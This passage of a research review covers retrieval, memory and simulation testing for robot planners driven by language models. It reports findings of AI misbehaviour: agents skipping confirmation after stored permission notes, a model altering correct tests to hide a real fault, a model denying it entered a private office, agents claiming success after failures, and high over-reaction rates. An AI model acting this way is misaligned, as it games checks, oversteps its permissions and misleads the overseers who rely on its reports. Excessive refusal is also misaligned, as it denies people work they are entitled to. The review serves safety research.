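| Café | 83% | 70% | 89% |
| Canteen | 70% | 73% | 89% |
| Kitchen | 73% | 74% | 84% |
| Lounge | 78% | 79% | 83% |

Ordinary retrieval hurt performance only in the café and made little difference elsewhere. The drop is probably not a fluke, because in a text-only version GPT-4o also fell from 82% to 68% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 85% to 68%. Vocabulary may be the reason. The café goals name states, such as "Active" and "Closed", while the other three settings use actions, such as "switchon" and "switchoff". The action names are closer to the words of the request, which may make a mismatch easier to notice. Weaker models gained from the same retrieval. BLIP-2, for example, rose from 13% to 28% in the café, perhaps because it had more to learn from extra examples of the format.

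The conflict rules work as follows:

1. The search returns the five stored requests most similar to the new one.
2. GPT-4o picks out the action and the object in the new request and in each stored one.
3. If two requests have the same object and different actions, or the same action and different objects, they conflict.
4. The system drops the conflicting requests and passes the rest to the planner with their stored goals.
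5. It also edits the search index, a network in which similar entries are linked. If one stored request agrees with the new one and another conflicts with it, the system cuts the link between the two, so that later searches are less likely to move from one to the other.

In symbols, with *a* for the action and *o* for the object, the first rule is

$$\text{sim}(s_1, s_2) \ge \theta \;\wedge\; o_1 = o_2 \;\wedge\; a_1 \ne a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{conflict}(s_1, s_2)$$

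Here θ is a similarity threshold that Ma and colleagues set using 800 labelled examples. The second rule swaps the roles of action and object, so a request for an apple conflicts with a request for a bottle.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the retrieved requests contained conflicts, without giving it the rules. This raised café accuracy from 70% to 84%, and the rules added another five points, so most of the benefit came from asking the model to check for conflicts rather than from the rules.

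The gain may also be smaller for a robot with more varied work. A stored request that passes the rules has the same action and object as the new one, so its stored goal is often the right goal for the new one too. The rules would not help with the shelf either, because "Assemble the shelf" has the same action and object whichever version is in the box.

A further test used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, in the text-only café. With ordinary retrieval, accuracy fell from 71% to 63% when 10% irrelevant sentences were mixed in, and to 54% with 10% contradictory sentences. With the conflict rules, it fell from 92% to 89% and 85% respectively. Contradictory sentences therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as irrelevant ones with either method. With both kinds of noise together, accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell to 48%, but the result for the conflict rules is unusable because the printed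 score and drop do not match.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated their method on a simulated robot waiter, though they describe the method as robust in the real world. When asked to turn on the hall light, the robot told a guest that the light was already off.

### When similar material helps

The two studies seem to disagree. Manuals for similar furniture improved GPT-4o's answers, while similar requests made its answers in the café worse.

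Much of the difference lies in what the search could return. Temiraliev and colleagues restricted it to furniture of the same type, so a chair retrieved only other chairs. When they lifted this restriction, F1 fell from 0.513 to 0.441, slightly below the score with no retrieval. The ordinary search in the other study had no such restriction, and GPT-4o's average over the four settings fell from 76% without retrieval to 74% with it. Retrieval by similarity alone gave GPT-4o almost no benefit in either study, but retrieval helped once a second test had confirmed that the match was of the right kind.

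The scoring also differs, because F1 gives partial credit and a request about a light is either right or wrong. Another chair's manual therefore helps if it shows how legs usually join a seat, while one wrong word reverses the meaning of a request about a light.

Partial-credit scoring can miss the error that ruins a physical job. A planner that followed the old shelf manual could score a perfect 1, because the score measures only which parts connect, not screw length. A higher average score after retrieval is weak evidence that any particular retrieved item is safe to act on.

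### Harmless material, worse decisions

Retrieved material can also change how a model treats a request, even when the material is harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for supplying a language model with retrieved text. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. When all five paragraphs were safe, the rate was still 7.9%.

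In the cases that An and colleagues examined, the models sometimes used harmless facts in harmful ways. They also added their own knowledge, although they were told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that relevant documents make a topic seem acceptable, and that training to refuse harmful questions does not carry over to summarising sources. The effect varied widely, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safe documents raised the rate only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

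The models should have refused every question in the test, so these percentages do not apply to the more common case, in which a robot gets a reasonable request but has a wrong instruction for carrying it out. The result still undermines the safeguard of approving every document in the store and then trusting whatever the planner produces from them.

Padding a task description can also make plans less safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added between 2 and 64 redundant actions to each of 50 task descriptions without changing the dangers involved. Averaged over seven models, the feasibility score fell by 15.0 percentage points and the safety score by 18.6. For GPT-5-mini, feasibility stayed near perfect while safety fell by 22.9 points, so checking only whether the robot can carry out the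 plan would miss the problem. Many manuals contain similar padding, such as steps for accessories the owner doesn't have.

Notes from past work can mislead a model too. *The Memory Trap* measured how often agents apply a permission too broadly. During 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent usually wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without asking or checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet went ahead in 66–81% of episodes and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The notes all came from coding, but they had about the same effect on everyday tasks.

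When word-for-word transcripts replaced the notes, the rate still rose to between 10% and 60%. It was also hard to identify the dangerous notes by reading them, because broader wording did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

In another experiment, agents first made ten legitimate repairs in which a software test was out of date and needed updating. They then faced correct tests that had caught a real fault. In 82% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 with its own notes as memory altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory. A robot that once had to ignore a broken sensor might similarly ignore a working one later.

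The researchers ran these tests in software, on tasks they designed to expose the problem, and loaded every note automatically. A robot that searches its notes by similarity could make fewer errors, because it might never retrieve a note about deleting files when it is about to cut a cable. But flawed memories can also lead to more errors over time. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), when feedback rewarded shortcuts, software agents that stored their own answers were usually misled more often by the third round than in the first.

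### Instructions that do not fit the room

A planner may also receive instructions for something that isn't there. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with 2,574 prompts of this kind. Each prompt combined a household task with a written description of the objects in the room, and the model had to state the robot's goals. To create mismatches between the task and the room, the researchers mentioned an absent object in the task, removed an object that the task needed, replaced object names with synonyms, or swapped in the contents of an unrelated room.

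They then measured what share of the objects in the model's goals did not exist in the room. On the harder of two sets of household tasks, this share was 1.0% for GPT-4o with unaltered prompts. It rose to 7.6% when a needed object was missing and to 36.8% when the whole room was unrelated to the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with 2.2% and 6.0% in the same two cases. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. In unrelated rooms, 36.0% of the objects in Gemini 2.5 Flash's goals did not exist when its thinking mode was on, compared with 18.4% when it was off.

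Some of these errors are worse than others. If the room description lists a "pail" and the model writes "bucket", the measure counts the bucket as an invented object. A person would understand that the two words mean the same object, but the robot's next component might search for an exact match and find nothing.

The measure also misses a more dangerous error. When a model had to turn on a washing machine in a room without one, it set the goal of turning on the shower. The shower was in the room, so the model had not invented an object. The model should have written no plan. A robot with a retrieved washing-machine manual could make the same substitution and follow correct instructions on the wrong appliance.

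Chakraborty and colleagues told the models which objects they had invented and asked them to revise. This helped a lot when a single object was missing. But in rooms unrelated to the task, Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google, still invented 38.2% of its objects, down from 52.6%.

Newer models may instead be too cautious. On the snapshot tests in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models recognise and respond to risks, GPT-6 Astra had a harm rate of 0.4% and an over-reaction rate of 41.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a harm rate of zero and an over-reaction rate of 49.2%. On a working robot, over-reaction rates that high would probably cause many false alarms.

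### Misheard requests

When a request is spoken, speech recognition can introduce an error before the search begins. *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026) combined simulated errors of this kind with two existing safety benchmarks for robot planners and found that the errors can lead models to accept and carry out harmful instructions.

Speech recognition is weakest on names, which are the words a search depends on. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 speech models on spoken US street names and found that they got 44% wrong on average. Product names are also short, often unusual, and come with little context to correct a mistake. The furniture search was perfect only because it received the exact product name as text.

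A misheard request, like a wrong manual, is a common cause of failure. If the robot hears "off" as "on", it retrieves the right record for the wrong request, and the conflict rules find nothing to remove. Giving the model more time to think may not help either. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents* (Hu, 2026) found that more thinking time undid almost all of the harm from typing errors in requests to software agents, but none of the harm from speech-like input.

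### What a written plan leaves out

These tests can only grade what a plan contains. A list of furniture connections does not include screw lengths, so a robot might still strip the threads on the 9 pieces of furniture that GPT-4o got entirely right. Similarly, a goal such as "pan on mat" does not specify how level the gripper must hold a pan of hot oil. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) states that a valid plan does not guarantee safe motion, contact or force. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) likewise distinguishes decisions that match the user's intent from decisions that are physically feasible or safe.

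The tests can also make planners look worse than they would be on a robot. If a plan calls for a washing machine that doesn't exist, a robot may search the room, find nothing and stop. But if a wrong plan calls for a shower that does exist, the robot may carry it out. The share of jobs that would fail could therefore be higher or lower than the share of plans with errors.

Most of the scores also don't separate errors that a robot could undo from those it could not. Switching off the wrong light lowers the café planner's score as much as any other wrong goal, although someone can easily switch the light back on. The loss *L* in the rule for when a check is worthwhile therefore has to come from another source. *The Memory Trap* focuses on irreversible actions, but its examples are mostly payments and deletions, where grip force doesn't matter.

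Most of these tests also made perception easier than it is for a robot. The models in *HEAL* received an accurate written description of the room. In a small side test, three models that accept images mentioned an absent object more often when given only a picture than when given only the text. A robot has only its sensors, and its view changes as it moves. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models almost always behaved well in written scenarios, but did so much less often when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

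## Experiments with simulated robots

In a simulator, researchers can see what happens when a robot carries out a plan. Temiraliev and colleagues used GPT-4o to direct a robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. The robot was a small two-wheeled Jetbot with a simple gripper, in a workspace 10 metres square. It retrieved the complete manual once, at the start. It then took a picture of the scene, GPT-4o compared the picture with the manual and named the next part, and the robot drove to that part and carried it to the assembly point. They repeated these steps until the assembly was complete or had failed.

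The robot completed three of the five items it tried: a bench with four parts, a table with five and a chair with nine. It assembled 8 of the 12 parts of a desk before it confused one part with another, and it failed on a shelf with 21 parts.

The simulated task was much easier than assembling furniture. Every part was a 10 cm cube with its own colour and its number printed on all sides. The robot always had its exact position, and a rigid link held each cube to the gripper, so the robot could not drop one. Success therefore meant that GPT-4o chose the right cubes in a workable order and the robot carried them to one place. In the shelf example, the long and short screws would both be 10 cm cubes, and neither could pierce a panel.

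GPT-4o completed three of the five simulated items, which looks surprisingly good given that it got every connection right for only 9 of 102 pieces in the written test. The simulated task may have been easier because the model only had to name the next part and saw a new picture each time. The five items may also have been easy. The failure on the desk is more informative than the successes, because GPT-4o made a grounding error even with numbers printed on the parts. It still had to work out which number matched which drawing.

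Temiraliev and colleagues warn that "retrieval errors propagate into irreversible physical actions", but their demonstration does not test this, because the search always returned the right manual and nothing in the scene could break.

### A route that worked last time

Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested retrieval errors with a simulated robot that inspects corridors while out of contact with its operators. Its map is a network of places, such as the base, the target and safe waypoints, joined by passages that each have a travel cost. The robot can reuse recorded actions that worked in similar situations. The team changed the corridors so that some of these records became invalid.

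Each stored record has five parts:

- the purpose of the mission
- a description of the situation, including the robot's location, the target, visibility, obstacles, travel cost, battery range and the robot's confidence about its position
- the action the robot took
- the conditions that the action relied on
- counts of how often the same action succeeded and failed in equivalent situations.

The search keeps only records with the same purpose, location, target and mission phase. It then ranks them by

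$$S = 0.8\,S_{\text{env}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{agent}}$$

where $S_{\text{env}}$ measures how alike the surroundings are and $S_{\text{agent}}$ compares the robot's battery and its confidence about its position. Both run from 0 to 1. Before the robot reuses the best match, MemoGuard applies three checks, and the record has to pass them all.

1. The topology check rejects a record if an obstacle now blocks the passage it needs. It also rejects a record that relies on an alternate viewpoint, a second place from which to inspect the target, if that viewpoint is no longer available.
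2. The resource check requires $b - C \ge B_{\text{safe}}$, where *b* is the current battery level, *C* is the estimated cost of the action, and $B_{\text{safe}}$ is a safety floor, set at 25.
3. The outcome check calculates $R = n_s / (n_s + n_f)$ from the numbers of past successes and failures, and requires *R* to exceed a threshold. An action that succeeded 18 times and failed twice scores 0.9.

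If a record fails any check, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, picks one action from a fixed list.

The store held 11,558 records from earlier simulated runs. To make records invalid, Bhattacharjya and colleagues took ordinary scenarios and changed one thing in each. They blocked one or more passages, cut the starting battery by 15%, or removed the alternate viewpoint. The robot could still complete every altered mission. They compared four policies:

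| Policy | Missions completed | Ended below the battery floor | Battery ran out | Language-model calls per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the most similar record | 32.6% | 67.4% | 18.9% | 0 |
| Reuse it only above a similarity threshold | 32.7% | 67.1% | 18.9% | 0.53 |
| Ask the language model at every step | 83.5% | 16.5% | 2.2% | 18.58 |
| Reuse it only if it passes the three checks | 84.2% | 15.8% | 2.0% | 14.60 |

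The first two result columns add up to almost exactly 100% in every row, so nearly every failed mission also involved a battery violation. The two columns should count as one finding.

The threshold made almost no difference because the invalid records were similar to the present situation. If the surroundings match perfectly, the score is at least 0.8, however little charge the robot has. The score also doesn't account for whether the alternate viewpoint still exists. It does include obstacles near the robot, which may be why plain reuse did least badly when passages were blocked. In those trials, the robot ended below the floor 44.3% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the viewpoint was gone and 86.8% when the battery was low. A stricter threshold would not separate valid records from invalid ones with the same score.

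MemoGuard also did worst with a reduced battery. It lowered violations to 13.0% for blocked passages and 14.4% for missing viewpoints, slightly below the rates for asking the language model every time. With a reduced battery, violations fell only to 20.1%, compared with 17.9% for the language model. Bhattacharjya and colleagues attribute this to the check relying on cost estimates. A passage is either open or blocked, but a small error in the estimated cost can take the robot below its minimum battery level.

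The formula suggests another reason, since it covers only the next action. Suppose the battery is at 42, the next action uses 12 and the trip back to base uses another 10. The action passes because it leaves 30. The check would then reject the trip back, which leaves 20, but the robot would already have no way home that stays above the floor. A check on the whole remaining route would have stopped the first action. The outcome check doesn't help here either, because a record can keep a high success rate from earlier runs in which the robot started with a full battery.

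The checks probably read the simulator's true state, though the paper doesn't state this. It describes no sensor errors, and none of the three checks uses the robot's confidence about its position. Bhattacharjya and colleagues list uncertainty about position as future work. A real robot would have to detect a blocked passage with its own sensors. If it relied on an outdated map instead, the check would contain the same error as the stored record and wouldn't stop the robot from driving into the obstacle.

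Most of the improvement seems to come from calling the language model more often. With MemoGuard, the robot still called it 14.6 times per trial, compared with 18.6 when the model made every decision, so the checks allowed reuse only in a minority of cases. This saved about four calls per trial, or 3.67 seconds and 37 joules on the small onboard computer that Bhattacharjya and colleagues measured. They report neither the number of trials nor results for each check alone, so the 0.7-point advantage over constant reasoning could be due to chance, and it is unclear which check contributed most.

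### Outdated locations and lost details

MemoGuard had explicit conditions to check, but a household robot more often has a long history of what it saw and did, in which an object may appear in several places. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,554 episodes of this kind in simulated homes. In each episode, the model receives a history that contains the information it needs along with unrelated activity, then has to complete a new task by acting in the home.

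In 1,052 of the episodes, an object moves or changes state during the history. For example, a book goes from a bed to a box and then to a desk. An agent that looks for it on the bed has used an outdated record, although the history also contains the newer one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 53.9% of these episodes, and GPT-5.4-mini completed 25.8%. In another 263 episodes, the history shows a failed action that the agent has to work around. For example, if an attempt to open a drawer failed because it was locked, the agent has to use a different drawer. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60.5% of these episodes, and GPT-5.4-mini completed 19.0%.

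Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini, one of the weaker models, taking 100 from each of their four types of task. In 61.3% of these failures, the first error was to act on a memory that the history contradicted. In the locked-drawer episodes, the model more often had the right information but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. It could avoid the locked drawer and still choose an unusable one.

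How a system stored its history had a large effect. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the full history as text, one of four existing memory systems (MIRIX, MemVerse, MMA and TeleMem), or their own system, EMem. EMem replaces an object's old location when it records a new one and keeps a separate list of actions and their outcomes.

| Memory for GPT-5.4-mini | Object moved or changed | Earlier action failed |
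|---|---|---|
| Full text history | 25.8% | 19.0% |
| MIRIX | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| MemVerse | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| MMA | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| TeleMem | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| EMem | 58.1% | 44.1% |

Three of the existing systems did worse than the full text on both types of task. TeleMem did best of all when objects moved and worst when an earlier action had failed, so a system can track objects well without remembering what happened when the robot tried to use them. EMem did well on both, but the team that designed the test also built EMem. When the researchers switched off the part that stores object locations, EMem's score for moved objects fell from 58.1% to 46.1%.

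Storing more pictures to avoid such errors can lower the overall success rate. In a subset of 800 episodes, adding as many past images as would fit reduced GPT-5.4-mini's average success rate from 36.6% to 26.2% and increased the time per step from 4.1 to 39.1 seconds.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, seem to have found the opposite. Their benchmark, MeMoREval, has 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic. A two-armed robot first goes through a scripted series of events, such as seeing a mug go into a cabinet. The model then receives a request in a new session, with only its stored memory to rely on. It has to submit a complete plan, which the robot carries out without sending back new observations, so the model can't make up for a poor memory by searching the room.

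With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average success rate depended strongly on what the robot had stored:

| Stored information | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text records only | 39% |
| Text records and written descriptions of the images | 56–60% |
| Text records and the images themselves | 70% |
| Text records, images and a map of objects and their relations | 75% |

The low score for text is partly due to the design, which left colour and texture out of the text records. Descriptions could include them, but even descriptions of up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) did less well than the images. Like the caption that left out the blocked aisle, a description can omit a detail before anyone knows that it will matter. Storing images also required less model use, because no model had to describe them. Images did not do better with every model, however. With GLM 5.3 Flash, images alone were no better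 than the longest descriptions.

Liang and colleagues gave the model as many images as possible at once, while the agents in MeMoREval looked up particular moments, with at most five searches per request. Both results are consistent with keeping a large archive and retrieving a little of it. But the search then has to find the right moment, and an image of the book on the bed is as outdated as a sentence about it. MeMoREval mostly tests whether details are preserved, so it gives little evidence on outdated records.

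The experiment shows how much can depend on memory when the other parts of the system work. Without any memory, the agent completed 3 of the 53 tasks. With a handwritten list of the relevant facts, it completed all 53. These facts were in plain text, and the simulated robot had reliable skills for using them, whereas GPT-4o made many mistakes with the right furniture manual because it had to interpret drawings. Wang and colleagues also ran two successful demonstrations on a physical robot of the same type, using a map on which people had labelled the objects by hand.

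In both benchmarks, a wrong memory usually causes nothing worse than a failed task. For example, a robot that returns to the bed for a book that isn't there wastes a trip but damages nothing.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A robot can also cause harm when it has the right rule. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, published experiments that tested five of the company's Claude models on written and simulated versions of six everyday scenarios. The written answers were nearly always good, but in the simulator the models often failed to interpret their surroundings correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs.

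The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the results do not reflect real-world rates. A hundred runs put the rate for this scenario between roughly 22% and 40%, but they can't show how often a household robot would encounter it. The simulation also counts knife deliveries rather than injuries.

The comparison between the two versions is more useful than the rate itself because it shows that the models could apply the relevant rule when the text described the situation for them. A store of safety rules would probably add little here, because the models lacked an accurate picture of who and what was in the room. For the same reason, SayComply's high rate of compliant plans in a simulated office does not guarantee that a robot would comply as often if it had to recognise the situation through a camera.

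The robots' reports were unreliable too. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. An operator who relied on such a report would have no reason to look for a problem, and a system that stored it would later retrieve a false record.

### Repeating a choice that failed

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after something has gone wrong. The experiments used a simulated Franka Panda, a common research arm, with a two-fingered gripper. The simulation runs on the MuJoCo physics engine with the robosuite toolkit and scenes from LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. There are 40 tasks, each in three variants, and each contains a hidden obstacle that defeats the obvious approach. For example, a card may be too thin to pick up from above, or a box may have an invisible lid. The instructions do not mention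 the obstacle, so the agent is in much the same position as a robot whose search missed an important note.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of the 120 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. With up to three attempts, they reached 86.7% and 82.5%. On some tasks, however, the agents kept making the choice that had caused the failure:

- A thin card has a weight in one end and tips off its shelf if the robot slides that end out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries.
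- In a stacking task, one of four boxes is an empty carton that collapses under a load. After a collapse, the stack collapsed again on the next attempt in 15 of 17 cases, counting four models together.
- A clear lid covers a box that the robot has to fill. In 36 attempts, none of the four models ever removed it.

The agents usually changed the speed or position of a movement but not the decision behind it. They were physically capable of the right action. When the researchers told new agents the cause, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded in all nine attempts with the card, and Opus succeeded in all four with the boxes and three of four with the lid.

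A larger experiment varied how much the agent knew about the failure. Each model retried tasks it had failed, drawn from eight of the hardest task types, with one of four levels of information. Two rounds gave between 28 and 36 runs per model at each level.

| What the agent knew | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt had failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
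| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that worked in the simulator | 83% | 86% | 58% |

The third row shows how much one missing fact can help a robot that retrieves information. The last row resembles giving the robot a correct manual for the exact problem it faces. Even then, the two stronger models failed in about one run in six or seven, and Sonnet failed in about four in ten.

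Opus did slightly worse with the repair than with the cause alone, by three runs out of 30. Xie and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions can make an agent too rigid, while an agent that knows only the cause makes its own plan and adjusts it to what it sees and touches. The result is weak because the difference is so small and GPT-6 Astra improved with the repair. It is worth testing properly, because a retrieved procedure is often more detailed than the robot needs.

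Remembering earlier attempts still helped overall, despite the repeated choices. On tasks where the scene resets, GPT-6 Astra solved 86% within three attempts when it kept its history and 62% when a new agent made each retry. A reset in LEAF restores the same scene with the same hidden cause, so what the agent learned about that scene remains valid. In the MemoGuard experiments, reusing past experience caused failures because Bhattacharjya and colleagues changed the scene after the robot had stored its records.

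An agent may remember things that were never true. On the task with the invisible lid and another with a box that is too short, the agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the logs show that the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one run, Opus decided that the gripper had stopped because the cube had reached the bottom of the box, but the cube was resting on the lid. The agents had inspected the scene after the last release in only 14% of the false claims.

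A robot that keeps its own success counts would record these attempts as successes. MemoGuard's outcome check would then assign higher confidence to an action each time it failed unnoticed. Bhattacharjya and colleagues avoided this problem by building their store from simulated runs whose outcomes the simulator could determine, but a robot at work has no simulator to determine whether its actions succeeded.

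### What a reset hides

A simulator can restore the original scene after any failure, and in the stacking task the reset supplies a new carton. In a warehouse, the first collapse could ruin the goods even if the second attempt succeeded. Xie and colleagues use first-attempt success as their main measure because every reset in a real home would mean manual work for somebody.

Even first-attempt success overstates reliability when actions can't be undone, because it includes runs in which the agent made an error and repaired it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of cases, 6.7% without any error and 43.3% with a repair. For Opus 5.5, the shares are 15.0% and 32.5%. If all of those errors had been irreversible, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in 8 cases out of 120 instead of 60. Many of the errors were probably harmless, such as a missed grasp, so the figure for a job with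 some irreversible steps would lie in between. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, and ordinary jobs should produce fewer such errors.

Agents were also poor at repairing damage to their own earlier work. Xie and colleagues tracked completed steps in 13 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra undid at least one of them in about half of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%, for instance by knocking over a block while closing a lid. Depending on the model, agents restored everything they had undone in only 10–32% of those attempts. They tended to mark a step as finished and not look at it again. The formal analysis's formula for a whole job doesn't account for undone steps, because it assumes that a completed step stays completed.

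In a few of the tasks, the rules make an action final. In one, the robot must put an exact number of cubes into a box and can't take any out again. In another, it gets one chance per attempt to pull a board out from under a cube. The main results combine these with other tasks, so they don't show whether agents take more care when an action is final.

Xie and colleagues tried a prompt, LEAF-Lite, that tells the agent to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements before making an irreversible one. The agent must also recheck finished steps and, after a failure, change at least one important physical choice. With GPT-6.1-Sol, another OpenAI model, success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0% (18 more cases out of 120), while first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5% (six more cases). Most of the benefit therefore came from retries, which would not be possible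 for a robot that had already cut the panel or crushed the carton.

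## Experiments on physical robots, and how well simulation predicts them

Trials on physical robots are slow, expensive and few because resetting the robot and its surroundings takes work. Researchers therefore test most systems in simulation first and hope the results carry over. The difference between a system's performance in simulation and on hardware is called the sim-to-real gap.

### Why success in simulation may not transfer

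Contact is hard to simulate. A simulator calculates the forces between two surfaces from a few numbers, such as one friction value per material, but real chipboard has soft and dense patches, and a real screw may sit crooked in the driver. Small differences in these forces decide whether an object stays in the gripper. In *RAAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on a real arm. It put a 3D-printed carrot on a familiar plate in 9 of 20 trials but a 3D-printed orange in only 3, and they note that a round orange easily slips out as the gripper closes. A simulator with slightly too much friction could have hidden that difference. General models also lack precision. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine language models that controlled real arms directly could perform a variety of tasks, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within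 a practical number of actions.

Real camera images contain grain, glare and motion blur, and cameras eventually get bumped. Li and colleagues report that in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, succeeded in 93.9% of runs on the standard LIBERO tasks, 73.0% with added sensor noise and 53.2% with the camera moved. But in *SGMR* (2026), two policies on a real arm still succeeded in 74 and 66 of 90 trials after the researchers changed the angle of the main camera.

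A robot's estimate of its own position drifts. If its wheels slip and it misjudges distance by 1%, it is a metre off after 100 metres, and so is every location it stores from then on. Its memory links the right object to the wrong place. Robot arms have a smaller version of this problem because they locate objects through calibrated cameras. On simulated images of objects lying on a table, the method in RAAG had a median error of 1.19 cm with one camera and 0.30 cm with two. A one-centimetre error may be fine for picking up a carrot, but it is too large for putting a screw in a hole.

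Delay often has no effect in simulation because many simulators pause until the next command arrives, while a real room keeps changing. The policy on the real arm in RAAG needed about 0.17 seconds per decision and predicted ten movements at a time. If the arm carries out all ten at the speed of the training recordings, it moves for one second before the policy gets a new observation. A person walking at normal speed covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

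People also make stored information go out of date by moving objects. A simulated scene may have no people, and any it does have follow a script, whereas a real person might put the heatproof mat in a drawer or take the screwdriver to another room. A robot therefore needs to recheck its records much more often in an occupied home than a test in an empty one would suggest.

The stores in most experiments are also cleaner than a working robot's would be. Li and colleagues stored only successful runs, grouped by action, so the search could never return a failed attempt. Temiraliev and colleagues indexed every manual under the exact product name. After two years in a workshop, a store would contain outdated manuals, near-duplicates, and failed jobs that the robot had recorded as successes.

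In simulation, a search or a check can read the true state of the scene, as MemoGuard's checks probably do, while a real robot depends on its sensors. The effect on success can be small. Li and colleagues took object outlines directly from the simulator in their main tests. When they used a vision model adapted to simulated images instead, success on altered scenes fell only from 69.6% to 68.9%. But these objects were on a table in front of a camera, whereas a robot can't see whether a passage two corridors away is blocked.

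A simulator can be reset after a mistake that would be irreversible in the real world, and hardware experiments often avoid lasting consequences too. Li and colleagues restored the scene as closely as they could between attempts, which is easy with plastic fruit and a plate. Few laboratories will run 60 trials of a task like drilling into furniture, where a mistake does permanent damage. For a simulated test of recovery, Li and colleagues started from 856 states in which a policy had already failed, leaving out those that were physically unrecoverable, such as an object knocked off the table. This makes sense in a test of recovery, but it excludes the errors that matter most in this report.

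### Measuring the agreement

To test a simulator, researchers usually run several policies both in it and on hardware, then compare the success rates. Let $x_i$ be the real success rate of policy *i* and $y_i$ its simulated one. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and is near 0 if there is no linear relation.

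The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the *N* policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max_j \; |x_i - x_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real-world performance among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these values over all policies. A lower average is better.

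Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on hardware, and 50%, 30% and 35% of the time in simulation. The correlation is 0.91. The simulator reverses the order of the second and third policies, whose hardware success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.033. The simulator underestimates every policy by 20 to 30 points even though both values look good. It can help a team choose a policy, but it gives the wrong failure rate for the one they choose, and the formulas for a whole job and for whether a check is worthwhile both depend on that rate.

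*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced MMRV along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for policies trained on real data. MMRV was meant to correct a flaw in plain rank correlation, which counts every swap in the ranking equally, even between policies whose real results differ only by noise.

*AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with trials on real robots and found it unreliable. The two sometimes matched well, for instance at opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink and often succeeded with the real one. The same simulator flaws can affect policies differently, so good agreement for one policy is weak evidence that the simulator will predict another's performance. AutoEval uses a real robot and automates the scoring and resetting, which cuts evaluators' time by more than 99% but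 works only for scenes that a robot can reset.

Newer simulators do much better. *PolaRiS* (2025) turns short videos of real scenes into simulated ones. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests general-purpose policies on real robots. The policies also received some training on simulated data to achieve this, so the policy in the simulator may differ slightly from one that has learned only from real robots.

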